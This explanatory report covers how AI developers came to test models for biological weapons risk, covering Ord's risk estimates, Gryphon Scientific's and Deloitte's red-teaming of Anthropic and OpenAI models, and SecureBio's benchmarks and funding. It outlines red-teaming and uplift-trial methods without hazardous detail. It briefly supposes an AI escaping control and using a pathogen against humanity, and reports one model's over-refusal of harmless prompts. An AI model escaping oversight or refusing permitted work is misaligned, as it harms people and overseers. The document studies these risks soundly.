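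The best-known attempt to compare AI and pandemics in numbers is *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse or tyranny from which humanity never recovers, over the next hundred years. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human ones), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. On these figures, an engineered pandemic is about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The researcher MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, admired the book but doubted that anyone could be even that precise.

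### How the worst case drives the ranking

These risks can still rank high when their probability is low, because they could kill so many people. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million people, and a local attack has a 5% chance of killing 1,000. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 100,000 expected deaths for the pandemic and 50 for the attack. Even if the pandemic were a thousand times less likely than that, it would account for 100 expected deaths, twice as many as the attack.

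Past violence follows a similar pattern. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an estimate that a chemical or biological attack becomes only about three times rarer with each tenfold rise in its death toll. Each tenfold step therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one below, and most of the expected harm comes from the largest and rarest events. But to estimate the risk of extinction, they had to extend this pattern from attacks that mostly killed nobody to one that kills five billion people.

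Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other methods gave widely different estimates, which shows how uncertain the risk remains given the available data. One method used an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave engineered pandemics a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, or about 0.02% a year. Another used the risk of laboratory accidents and misuse, and its low-end estimate was 1.6 in 100 million a year, more than ten thousand times smaller. For that estimate, they assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end civilisation, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". They acknowledged the uncertainty but argued that it isn't reassuring, because when an estimated risk is tiny, an error is more likely to have made it too low than too high.

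In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) searched Ord's chapter for the argument behind the 1 in 30 estimate. He found familiar facts about laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of biotechnology, but nothing to show that anyone would soon be able to make a pathogen that could end civilisation. He noted that a thousand-page risk assessment commissioned by the US government modelled at most 80 million deaths. One reader replied that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century, and that today's evidence is a poor guide to what an amateur biologist could do in 2085. That is a fair point, but it also means that existing evidence can't do much to confirm Ord's estimate.

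Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics are uncertain, and estimates of the risk from AI are probably more so. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* reports a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years at anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, argued that Ord greatly overestimated the risks from both pandemics and AI.

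When researchers rank threats using uncertain estimates, a threat may come top because it really is the most dangerous or because they overestimated it. The larger the errors, the more often overestimation is the reason. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats and is typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the top threat was about 60,000 times less likely than the researcher believed. Ranking threats this way also favours speculative dangers over well-studied ones such as asteroids, because only estimates of speculative dangers can be so far wrong.

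An error of that size would overturn the invented example by cutting the pandemic's expected deaths from 100,000 to fewer than two. But titotal simulated estimates of extinction and says the result could itself be wrong by orders of magnitude. A pandemic that kills 100 million people is much easier to imagine, since the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million.

Forecasts also differ much more on extinction than on very large pandemics. 80,000 Hours relies most on a tournament in which subject experts and experienced forecasters estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The groups' median estimates for a biological event that kills at least a tenth of humanity were between about 1% and 3%. For extinction, they ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, a 500-fold gap. 80,000 Hours warns that nobody has shown much skill at forecasting decades ahead, that individual answers varied enormously,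 and that the organisers chose experts who already worked on catastrophic risks. Still, the case for taking very large pandemics seriously is better supported than any figure for extinction, and a developer does not need to accept Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 to think that its models should be tested for biological risk.

### The people who worked on both

Much of this thinking came from the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of it. The institute organised the 2008 conference, where AI was one of several dangers discussed. The following year Bostrom began a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute later set up separate teams for AI governance and biological risk. Ord worked there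 too, and ideas passed in both directions between the institute and effective altruism.

Open Philanthropy became the institute's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Much of the 2018 grant went unspent because the philosophy faculty limited hiring. At the institute's peak, about 40 staff worked in crowded offices, along with visitors and interns. A two-year programme for young researchers began in 2018, as did scholarships for doctoral students in subjects from computer science to clinical medicine and zoology. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after years of conflict with the faculty.

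Several of its people moved between the two subjects:

- Andrew Snyder-Beattie worked on extinction risk in general, represented the institute at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in 2017, and now oversees biosecurity grants that include tests of AI models.
- Jan Brauner was the lead author of a widely cited study of which government measures slowed COVID-19. By 2024 he was a co-author of a survey of thousands of AI researchers about the future of their field.
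- Allan Dafoe, who led the AI governance team, and his colleague Jade Leung joined the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis in writing a 2020 paper on how to trace an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it. Tom Inglesby, the head of the Johns Hopkins centre, was another co-author.
- Lewis and Leung then worked with Ord and others on a 2021 report about Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Lewis also contributed to the 80,000 Hours guide.

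Some of the institute's junior researchers also spent time in government. When AI companies began looking for people who understood both biology and AI, a small group had already been sharing offices and writing papers together for years. These careers don't show that anyone planned to make biology the centre of AI testing.

80,000 Hours helped bring in newcomers. In 2020 its list of recommended problems put AI first and global catastrophic biological risks second. It tells people with a background in biology that they may do more good in biosecurity even if AI is the larger danger, and suggests that people in policy could work on both. Its pandemic guide directs readers to Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team and to the Founders Pledge report on biological catastrophes. Coefficient Giving recommends the 80,000 Hours job board. A newcomer could easily follow these links and read much the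 same account from each organisation, although 80,000 Hours also links to Thorstad's criticism.

The funding has a similar structure. One person has led both AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving since about early 2025, with separate teams underneath. Newer training programmes also draw on the funder's ideas. *Why we’re launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* describes the rationale for the 2026 fellowship as a synthesis of recent thinking by Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team and the network around it.

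### Skill as the missing ingredient

For years, people in this community saw AI and pandemics as largely separate dangers. Language models connected the two through a threat model biosecurity researchers already had. To cause a catastrophe with a pathogen, a person needs the intent, the materials and the skill. Very few people have the intent. According to 80,000 Hours, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that published research and cheap made-to-order DNA have already made the information and materials too easy to get. If he is right, the world's main protection is that hardly anyone who wants to do this knows how.

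Suppose, again using invented numbers, that one person in ten million would start a pandemic if they could, and that 10,000 people have the skill. The expected number of people with both the will and the skill is 0.001. If some technology gives a million people the skill, that number rises to 0.1, a hundredfold increase, without anyone becoming more malicious. The calculation assumes that skilled people are as likely as anyone else to be dangerous. They may well be less likely, because years of training and supervision give colleagues a chance to notice a problem. In that case, giving the skill to people outside the profession would add even more risk than the calculation suggests.

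Ord made this argument about biotechnology in general before chatbots were any good at biology. About four years after the book, he extended it to language models in a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, saying they were speeding up a process already under way. A general model could act as a private tutor, explaining unfamiliar methods, answering follow-up questions and suggesting why an experiment had failed. That might replace some of the tacit knowledge that a novice would otherwise pick up from experienced colleagues. Specialised AI tools for designing proteins mostly help people who are already highly skilled, in 80,000 Hours' view. People concerned about this threat therefore focus on the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the public. Researchers have since tested whether the tutoring works in a real laboratory.

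The standard example of intent without enough skill is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s. Some of its members had advanced training in chemistry and biology, but its attempts at a biological weapon failed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it wanted such weapons to cause human extinction, and Ord describes it as seeking the destruction of humanity. Thorstad says that the research record clearly contradicts this. He also cites work by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who called it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks, and expected any real attack to be crude. The cult's failure suggests that lack of practical skill is a serious barrier, high enough that an AI tutor that helps a little might make no difference.

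People who fear losing control of AI have another reason to care about biology. An AI system that escaped human control could use a pathogen to threaten or weaken humanity, and 80,000 Hours argues that this would take fewer resources than launching a nuclear missile. For people with this fear, testing whether a model understands dangerous biology helps show both what a terrorist could do with the model and what the model might one day do by itself.

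### Why part of the case stays private

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone do harm. Bostrom wrote about the general idea in 2011, and in 2019 Lewis, Millett, Sandberg, Snyder-Beattie and Gigi Gronvall applied it to biotechnology. The most convincing proof that AI makes a biological attack easier would be a detailed account of how to carry one out, but publishing that account would help attackers.

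Biosecurity researchers therefore tend to describe the worst scenarios only in outline. 80,000 Hours warns people entering the field about information hazards, and notes that even searching for overlooked dangers could uncover something better left unknown. Founders Pledge gives donors a checklist to screen grants for these hazards.

Outsiders can find this secrecy exasperating. Thorstad complains that he had trouble getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat was supposed to be, so he began by collecting reasons for doubt. Withholding a recipe is sensible, but it means critics have to take some claims on trust from a small group of people who share employers, funders and co-authors, and who mostly entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious.

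Fear of information hazards also explains less of the secrecy than it might seem to. It is a good reason to omit methods and organisms, but a much weaker reason to omit the broad steps behind a probability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie published that kind of reasoning without revealing anything dangerous. Apart from the conference survey, their estimates were at least 200 times lower than Ord's, but those estimates were deliberately conservative and excluded the future advances in biotechnology that worried Ord most.

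### The 2026 call for proposals

Coefficient Giving set out the current version of the argument in April 2026, when it invited proposals for biosecurity projects. Coefficient Giving (2026) worried that people might use AI to pursue new weapons, and raised the possibility that AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm. It also worried that well-meaning scientists might create something catastrophic, even without AI.

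Much of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) has little to do with AI models. It begins with protective masks and cleaner indoor air, which would help against almost any airborne disease, and also covers advocacy and training. The section on safeguards names "terrorists, states, or AI agents" as the possible users of biological weapons. Its main priorities for AI are better tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards that still work as models improve. Suggested projects include an organisation that would regularly check whether a well-resourced group could get around AI companies' protections, and research on how quickly freely downloadable models are catching up.

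The call also asks for tests of whether models can help experts with new and dangerous pathogens. Several earlier studies looked at how much models help novices. Coefficient Giving wants evaluations credible enough to "unambiguously prompt action if they trigger".

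## How did a biodefence contractor come to run the first AI biology tests?

In early 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a small Maryland consultancy, to test its models for biological risk. Gryphon had advised US agencies on laboratory accidents, biological weapons and disease outbreaks for most of two decades. OpenAI had already asked outside experts to probe GPT-4 for many risks, including biological ones, but Gryphon's work appears to be the earliest publicly described systematic testing for biological risk.

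### Government work before AI

Rocco Casagrande founded Gryphon in 2005. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him as a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Gryphon's best-known government job concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible to understand it better. The Obama administration paused federal funding for some of these experiments in October 2014, after laboratory safety lapses and a long argument about whether published methods might help terrorists.

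The National Institutes of Health gave Gryphon a $1.1 million contract the following March to weigh the risks and benefits. The resulting assessment ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) explains that the government wanted evidence for the federal advisory board drafting a new funding policy. Gryphon's assessment is probably the thousand-page one that Thorstad used against Ord, which would mean that a leading critic of extreme estimates and the AI developers have both relied on Gryphon.

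Casagrande (2016) stressed that *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* was comparative. His team estimated how much riskier it was to work with modified strains of influenza viruses and coronaviruses than with the natural ones. They could not say how likely an accidental disaster was in absolute terms, because nobody had collected the necessary data on laboratory safety.

Uplift is the same kind of comparison, and it also doesn't show how likely a disaster is. One part of the 2015 study was even closer to the later AI work, because it dealt with how someone might misuse published research. Testers of language models ask much the same question about a chatbot's answers.

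Gryphon also had programmers who knew language models. It was building software for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases to find vaccine misinformation on Twitter and answer it with explanations drawn from about 3,500 scientific publications. An AI developer looking for people who understood both dangerous pathogens and chatbots would have had few firms to choose from.

### What Gryphon did for Anthropic

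In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023 that Anthropic had approached Gryphon to red-team its models, and that the firm had been working with AI developers since February. He did not say why Anthropic had picked Gryphon.

Gryphon's staff, who included virologists and microbiologists with advanced degrees, wrote a rubric of several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon, from the choice of organism to the timing of an attack. The questions concentrated on points where an attacker would probably lack critical knowledge. This approach makes sense if a lack of skill is what holds attackers back. If each gap in knowledge stops some would-be attackers, an AI model that fills most of the gaps is more dangerous than one that gives detailed help with only one step.

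Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the team asked every question at least ten times. Casagrande reported that the models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

Near-perfect accuracy on critical questions is the more worrying of those two results, although Casagrande did not say publicly how many questions it applied to. A model that is right only one time in five has an 89% chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten tries, but that may be little use to a novice, who has no easy way of telling which of the ten to believe. Errors also accumulate over a long project. If a model is right 90% of the time at each of ten steps, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

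The team also wanted to know how fast the models were improving. With the developers' help, it tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. Ten tries are enough to show that a model can sometimes answer a question, but it takes many more to measure accuracy well enough to detect small differences between versions.

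The simulated older models did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the next generation, perhaps only a year away, would make fewer mistakes. He wrote that his team would probably have called the risk low if it had done the study a year earlier, and that a year later truly dangerous models might already have been available. It was reasonable to expect models to keep improving, but his timetable was less well supported. It extrapolated from a short trend, and he published no scores that would let anyone else check it.

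Casagrande acknowledged a larger gap in the rubric, which tested the models' knowledge but did not measure uplift. He told the senators that nobody had yet run a big enough experiment to measure uplift, and that a small comparison Gryphon had worked on with the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had given mixed results.

Other specialists doubted that knowledge was the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), she argued that each stage of a weapons programme needs different, highly trained people with hands-on experience. Gryphon's rubric could not test for that. However, one member of Gryphon's team, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the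 models could troubleshoot common laboratory problems about as well as a postdoctoral researcher. This is some evidence that models can put tacit knowledge into words, but it is one expert's judgment of written advice that nobody tried in a laboratory.

### The workshops

Anthropic then asked Gryphon to list the kinds of misuse that its models should learn not to assist. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts and asked them which scenarios they considered dangerous and what missing knowledge was preventing each one.

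Their answers went well beyond pandemics. They included the collapse of an ecosystem, damage to the part of the economy that depends on biology, harm to an ethnic minority's quality of life, attacks on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and the recovery of information deliberately removed from sensitive scientific documents. Casagrande hoped the list would keep developers from seeing AI safety through "a narrow lens".

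Few of these scenarios would meet the definition of a global catastrophic biological risk. Anthropic's published tests have nonetheless stayed close to the catastrophic end, and its 2026 system card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 says the company focuses primarily on chemical and biological risks with catastrophic consequences. The broader list is compatible with this focus, because Anthropic wanted it for training its models to refuse, and a company can train models to refuse many kinds of request while testing in depth for only the worst. But the difference suggests that today's tests emphasize mass death more because of what developers chose to measure than because the experts they consulted had narrow concerns. Gryphon's rubric had the same emphasis from the start, since it was designed to identify which organisms would do the most harm.

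### Why Anthropic started with biology

Anthropic published its own account five days after the White House announced the voluntary commitments of July 2023. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported that "top biosecurity experts" spent more than 150 hours over six months testing Anthropic's model through a secure interface without the usual safeguards. Anthropic did not name the experts, but Semafor later reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon for the work. This influential line of testing began with a small effort, since 150 hours is a little under four weeks of full-time work for one person.

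The company called biology a "test project" and wanted a method it could repeat in other areas. It would work with specialists to define what information is dangerous, have them spend at least 100 hours probing the model, and then turn what they learned into automated tests that could run on every new version. It expected the same approach to help later with other dangers, such as deception by AI systems.

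Anthropic gave two practical reasons for working on national security. People in that field already had extensive expertise that could help with threat models and tests, and governments knew the subject, so companies and officials could work on it together. By contrast, in 2023 no government department had spent decades on a danger like an AI system that deceives its makers, and a company could not hire a contractor with twenty years' experience of it.

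These reasons explain the choice of national security better than the choice of biology, because nuclear weapons and cyberattacks also have long-established experts and attentive governments. Anthropic did not explain in its account why biology went first. One of several possible explanations is that its staff already believed engineered pandemics were the worst of these threats.

The findings gave Anthropic a reason to continue. Its model sometimes produced expert-level information, rarely in most of the areas tested but more often in others, and larger models did better. The company thought any advantage over the internet was probably small but growing fairly fast, and that the danger could become real within two or three years. It also found that changes to training and automatic filters reduced harmful answers, and it had already put such filters on its public model. Developers could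 therefore reduce the risk once they had found it, which must have made biology a more attractive subject for testing.

By September 2026, just after that period ended, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as having reached its CB-1 level, though only as a precaution.

### OpenAI's wider net

OpenAI had tested GPT-4 more broadly, without singling out biology. From August 2022 it recruited more than 50 outside experts to try to get the model to behave harmfully and report what they found. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists thirteen main fields of expertise, including biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, fairness, law, education and healthcare.

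OpenAI conceded that the way it recruited participants probably favoured risks that were already prominent among academics and at AI companies. It also noted that participants tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. Critics make a stronger version of this point about biology testing as a whole. If a company asks its existing contacts which dangers to look for, they will probably name ones it already has in mind, whoever pays them.

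By October 2023 Gryphon had other AI clients. Its chief scientific officer, Margaret Rush, said in *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (2023) that the firm was working with three leading developers, the US government and another G7 government. She was pitching the firm to potential partners for a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies.

Rush also said that Gryphon was developing "Red Lines", levels of ability at which a model's risk of enabling misuse would probably outweigh its benefits to science and society. The firm wanted companies to use these lines to guide development and testing, though the talk included no examples of where it would draw them. Developers' safety frameworks use similar thresholds, but there is no public evidence that any company adopted Gryphon's.

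OpenAI also hired Gryphon, citing its national security experience, to help design the biology questions and marking rubrics for the tests reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Experts and novices were randomly assigned to answer the questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Casagrande had said his earlier work lacked this kind of comparison.

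Gryphon had a commercial interest in finding risks, because a consultancy that finds a serious danger can expect more work on it from governments and companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI were paying customers with products to sell, and might have preferred reassuring results. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, and because the details are sensitive, outsiders can't easily tell whether either affected the findings. Casagrande said he was surprised and dismayed by how capable the models were. According to Bloomberg Law, he brought White House officials a box of test tubes whose contents could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly. A chatbot had provided the recipe. The display illustrated how available the information and materials were, but it didn't test how hard the assembly would be.

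### The philanthropic money

Gryphon had also received money from Open Philanthropy, which in May 2020 recommended $2 million over three years for research on laboratory safety measures. Snyder-Beattie was the grant investigator. Open Philanthropy's *Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research* gives the purpose as filling critical gaps in the data to make catastrophic accidents less likely. A lack of this sort of data had limited the gain-of-function study.

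The grant had nothing to do with AI, and it is the only philanthropic grant to Gryphon that is easy to find. But it was worth nearly twice as much as the contract for the gain-of-function study, which was not trivial for a small firm. If it ran on schedule, it was still paying for work when Gryphon began testing models for Anthropic. It also means that the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme knew Gryphon well enough to fund it almost three years before Anthropic contacted the firm. Someone in that network could have recommended Gryphon, but there is no evidence that anyone did, and a developer could easily have found it through its government work.

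Gryphon's role therefore counts against the claim that philanthropists built biology testing. The firm was fifteen years old when it received the grant and had gained its expertise mostly through public contracts, and a developer commissioned the AI work. Gryphon would very probably have existed and been able to write its rubric even if Open Philanthropy had never funded biosecurity.

The argument that the funders mattered is stronger for Anthropic, the customer, than for Gryphon, the contractor. Effective altruists had ranked engineered pandemics and AI together for years, and that may have influenced Anthropic's decision to look for biological danger in the first place, although Gryphon's history can't show whether it did.

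### Deloitte takes over

On 29 April 2024 Deloitte (2024), the consulting and accounting firm, announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets. Gryphon's scientists, programmers and policy specialists were to move from a small government contractor to a very large one, joining Deloitte's practice serving the US government. Deloitte mentioned Gryphon's work on AI safety, but most of the announcement concerned public health, laboratory safety and emergency preparedness.

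Anthropic has continued to use the contractor. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps, much as Gryphon had marked models' answers in 2023. Two other contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, provided the participants. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, listed no such trial for the other six companies. It left out OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-4o, perhaps because the comparison concentrated on recent models.

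Deloitte also helped to develop one of the automated tests in Anthropic's system card of September 2026. The test has two long virology tasks that require a model to plan a complex project from beginning to end instead of answering separate questions. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Anthropic's other partners on the test were SecureBio, an Open Philanthropy grantee, and Signature Science, a Texas company that does scientific work for US government agencies.

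## Who writes and pays for the biology tests that AI developers use?

SecureBio, one of Anthropic's partners on that virology test, wrote or co-wrote five of seven prominent biology tests for AI models, and its researchers helped write a sixth. SecureBio has relied much more on philanthropy than Gryphon did, so it better supports the claim that funders shaped biology testing. But Open Philanthropy earmarked very little of its money for testing AI.

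### Seven tests

The Virology Capabilities Test is the set of troubleshooting questions on which OpenAI's Astra scored 55.8%. One of its two companion tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because someone might use them as weapons. The other, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, covers routine techniques and what to do when they fail.

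The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test from 2024, includes 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions about knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests everyday research skills such as searching the literature and finding mistakes in a protocol. FutureHouse designed it mainly to track how useful models are to scientists.

The two newest tests go beyond quizzes. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave models software tools and three tasks: designing DNA fragments, trying to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run, and programming a laboratory robot. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested which requests models refuse. They wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that it should answer.

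The last column of the table includes Reflection AI, a company that lets anyone download its models. It published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) in November.

| Test | Written by | Funding | What it tests | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Indirect, through Open Philanthropy's general support for SecureBio | Troubleshooting virology experiments | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Reflection |
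| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Indirect, as above | Practical work with dangerous human pathogens | Meta, Reflection |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | Indirect, as above | Routine laboratory techniques | Meta, Reflection |
| WMDP (biology) | A large team that included SecureBio researchers | Unclear | Knowledge that could be misused | Meta |
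| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | Unclear | General research skills | Anthropic, Meta |
| ABC-Bench | SecureBio, with a co-author at Active Site | Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, unnamed "collaborator organizations" | Carrying out tasks with software tools | OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection |
| BioTIER | SecureBio | Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving, several unnamed AI firms | Refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones | Reflection |

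On a strict count, two of the seven tests trace back to effective altruist funders, because only the ABC-Bench and BioTIER papers acknowledge funding from them for the work. The count rises to five with the three other SecureBio tests, since general support for SecureBio helps pay for everything it does. Including WMDP makes six, if a link through some of its authors is enough. LAB-Bench came from outside this group, but that doesn't show who paid for it.

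How heavily some developers rely on a single supplier matters more than which count is used. All six automated biology tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* come from SecureBio, including World-Class Biology, which uses open-ended research problems. Meta drew on a wider range of sources. Of its eight tests, three came from SecureBio, and Meta developed two with Frontier Design Group. The other three were WMDP, LAB-Bench, and BioLP-Bench, a test of spotting errors in laboratory protocols.

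Buying tests from outside makes sense for a young company, which would need years to assemble a comparable group of specialists. It also makes results easier to compare across companies. But if SecureBio has overlooked something important, a developer that uses only its tests will overlook it too.

Test-writers and developers also exchange staff. Summer Yue, the contact for Meta's report, was one of the authors of WMDP.

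### SecureBio and its grants

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who worries that lack of skill is the main remaining barrier to a deliberate pandemic, co-founded SecureBio. In 2023, the same year Gryphon began testing chatbots for Anthropic, he and his colleagues published a paper on whether language models could give many more people access to biotechnology that could be misused. SecureBio researchers also studied whether releasing the weights of future models would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible.

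SecureBio works mainly on AI and early warning of pandemics. Its stated aim in AI is to measure how AI systems might contribute to global catastrophic biological risks and to find ways to reduce those risks. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* explains that developers could use good measurements directly in their safety frameworks. For early warning, SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory sequences genetic material to look for new threats.

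Open Philanthropy has funded both. An early grant provided $1.42 million over three years for research on the risks of advanced biotechnology. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a further $4 million in November 2024, also over three years. It also lists $3.43 million for the observatory and $570,000 for a related early-warning project.

Two much smaller grants were specifically for AI testing. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a March 2025 grant of $37,000 to find out how experts score on the Virology Capabilities Test when they work in groups. Open Philanthropy also gave $18,550 for an online dashboard that tracks how models score on biology tests.

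The six grants come to about $9.5 million. Only $55,550 of that, or 0.6%, was explicitly for testing AI, compared with $4 million for early warning. SecureBio could spend much of the remaining $5.4 million on AI tests, and probably did spend a good deal of it that way. These records therefore don't show how much Open Philanthropy spent on biology tests. They also contain no evidence that it chose what the tests should cover, and the founder of the organisation it funded already had a clear view of the danger.

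Open Philanthropy made the $1.42 million and $4 million grants from its biosecurity budget and funded the $37,000 study from its budget for risks from advanced AI. Its AI grants alone therefore greatly understate how much it gave SecureBio.

The small grants may have had a disproportionate influence. SecureBio's dashboard presents a dozen technical results in a form that an official can understand in seconds. Cai opened a talk for AI researchers, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, with a chart from the dashboard on which every line was rising.

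### How a test is made

Cai, who works on SecureBio's AI team, says each test should measure one ability, such as using biological software or helping with laboratory work. SecureBio combines tests to cover the abilities needed for one route to an attack. If the most worrying route changes, SecureBio can recombine the same tests.

Specialists write the questions and other specialists check them. For BioTIER, 15 experts with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review, and the reviewers had to agree before it was included. The team then used AI models to look for gaps in coverage and wrote more prompts to fill them.

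A typical question in the Virology Capabilities Test describes a laboratory problem and gives four to ten statements about it. The person or model answering gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false ones. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

This scoring rule explains why specialists do so badly. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right only 26% of the time. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time gets it right 53% of the time, so a modest difference in knowledge can double the score. The rule does make guessing almost useless, since the chance of guessing all six correctly is 1 in 64.

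SecureBio also needs human scores for comparison. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, describes how it got them. Experts who had not seen a question before had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it, using any resource except language models and colleagues. For several of the tests, SecureBio gave experts only questions that matched their specialties.

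In the best-known result, from April 2025, the leading model did better than 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. SecureBio released a new version of the test in July 2026, with 279 questions. The newest scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which covers the 107 questions that don't need images. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, led with 56.4%. Reflection's own model scored 52%, and experts scored 21.1%.

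Under the simplified assumptions above, scores of 21% and 56% would correspond to judging about 77% and 91% of individual statements correctly. The model would still be clearly ahead, but by about 14 percentage points instead of 35.

The time limits matter too. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to several AI models, the novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, against 5.1% for novices with only the internet and 22.2% for the experts. But the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts had. The comparison between the two groups of novices is fair, but the claim that novices with AI outperform experts is weaker, because the experts might have scored higher with more time.

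ABC-Bench has a similar weakness, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They paid biologists $200 for each task and allowed up to five hours. The biologists' average scores ranged from 20% to 33%, and every model beat the median biologist on all the tasks it agreed to attempt. But the format suited the models better, because the biologists had to write code for jobs that many of them would normally do by hand or with specialised software, and some lost marks through programming errors.

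SecureBio's tests also stop being useful quickly. All 13 downloadable models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, above the expert reference score of 31%. The four models in Meta's report scored between 78% and 86% on the biology part of WMDP. Once most models pass a test, developers can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous, so somebody has to fund a harder one.

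### When developers pay

Developers now pay some of these costs themselves. Marshall and colleagues disclose that several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development. Meta worked with Frontier Design Group and outside experts on its two private tests. For one of them, the experts wrote 60 full protocols for 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, and the team turned the protocols into 400 questions. This let Meta test relevant skills without putting the most sensitive material into the questions.

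The British government's AI Security Institute built Inspect, a program that SecureBio and Reflection both use to run tests on AI models. Britain's £100 million AI biosecurity laboratory could give public money a much larger role, but philanthropists are still the most visible funders of the seven tests in the table.

Taking money from developers creates an obvious conflict of interest. Marshall and colleagues say that BioTIER's funders had no part in designing the test or analysing the results, and did not see the paper before submission. These protections are useful, but the paper does not name the firms, so readers can't check whether those that paid did better than those that didn't.

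The results don't appear to favour any developer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest share among 52 models, but it also refused so many harmless prompts that it had the lowest score on those, at 76.3%. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on dangerous prompts fell by 15 percentage points between May and July.

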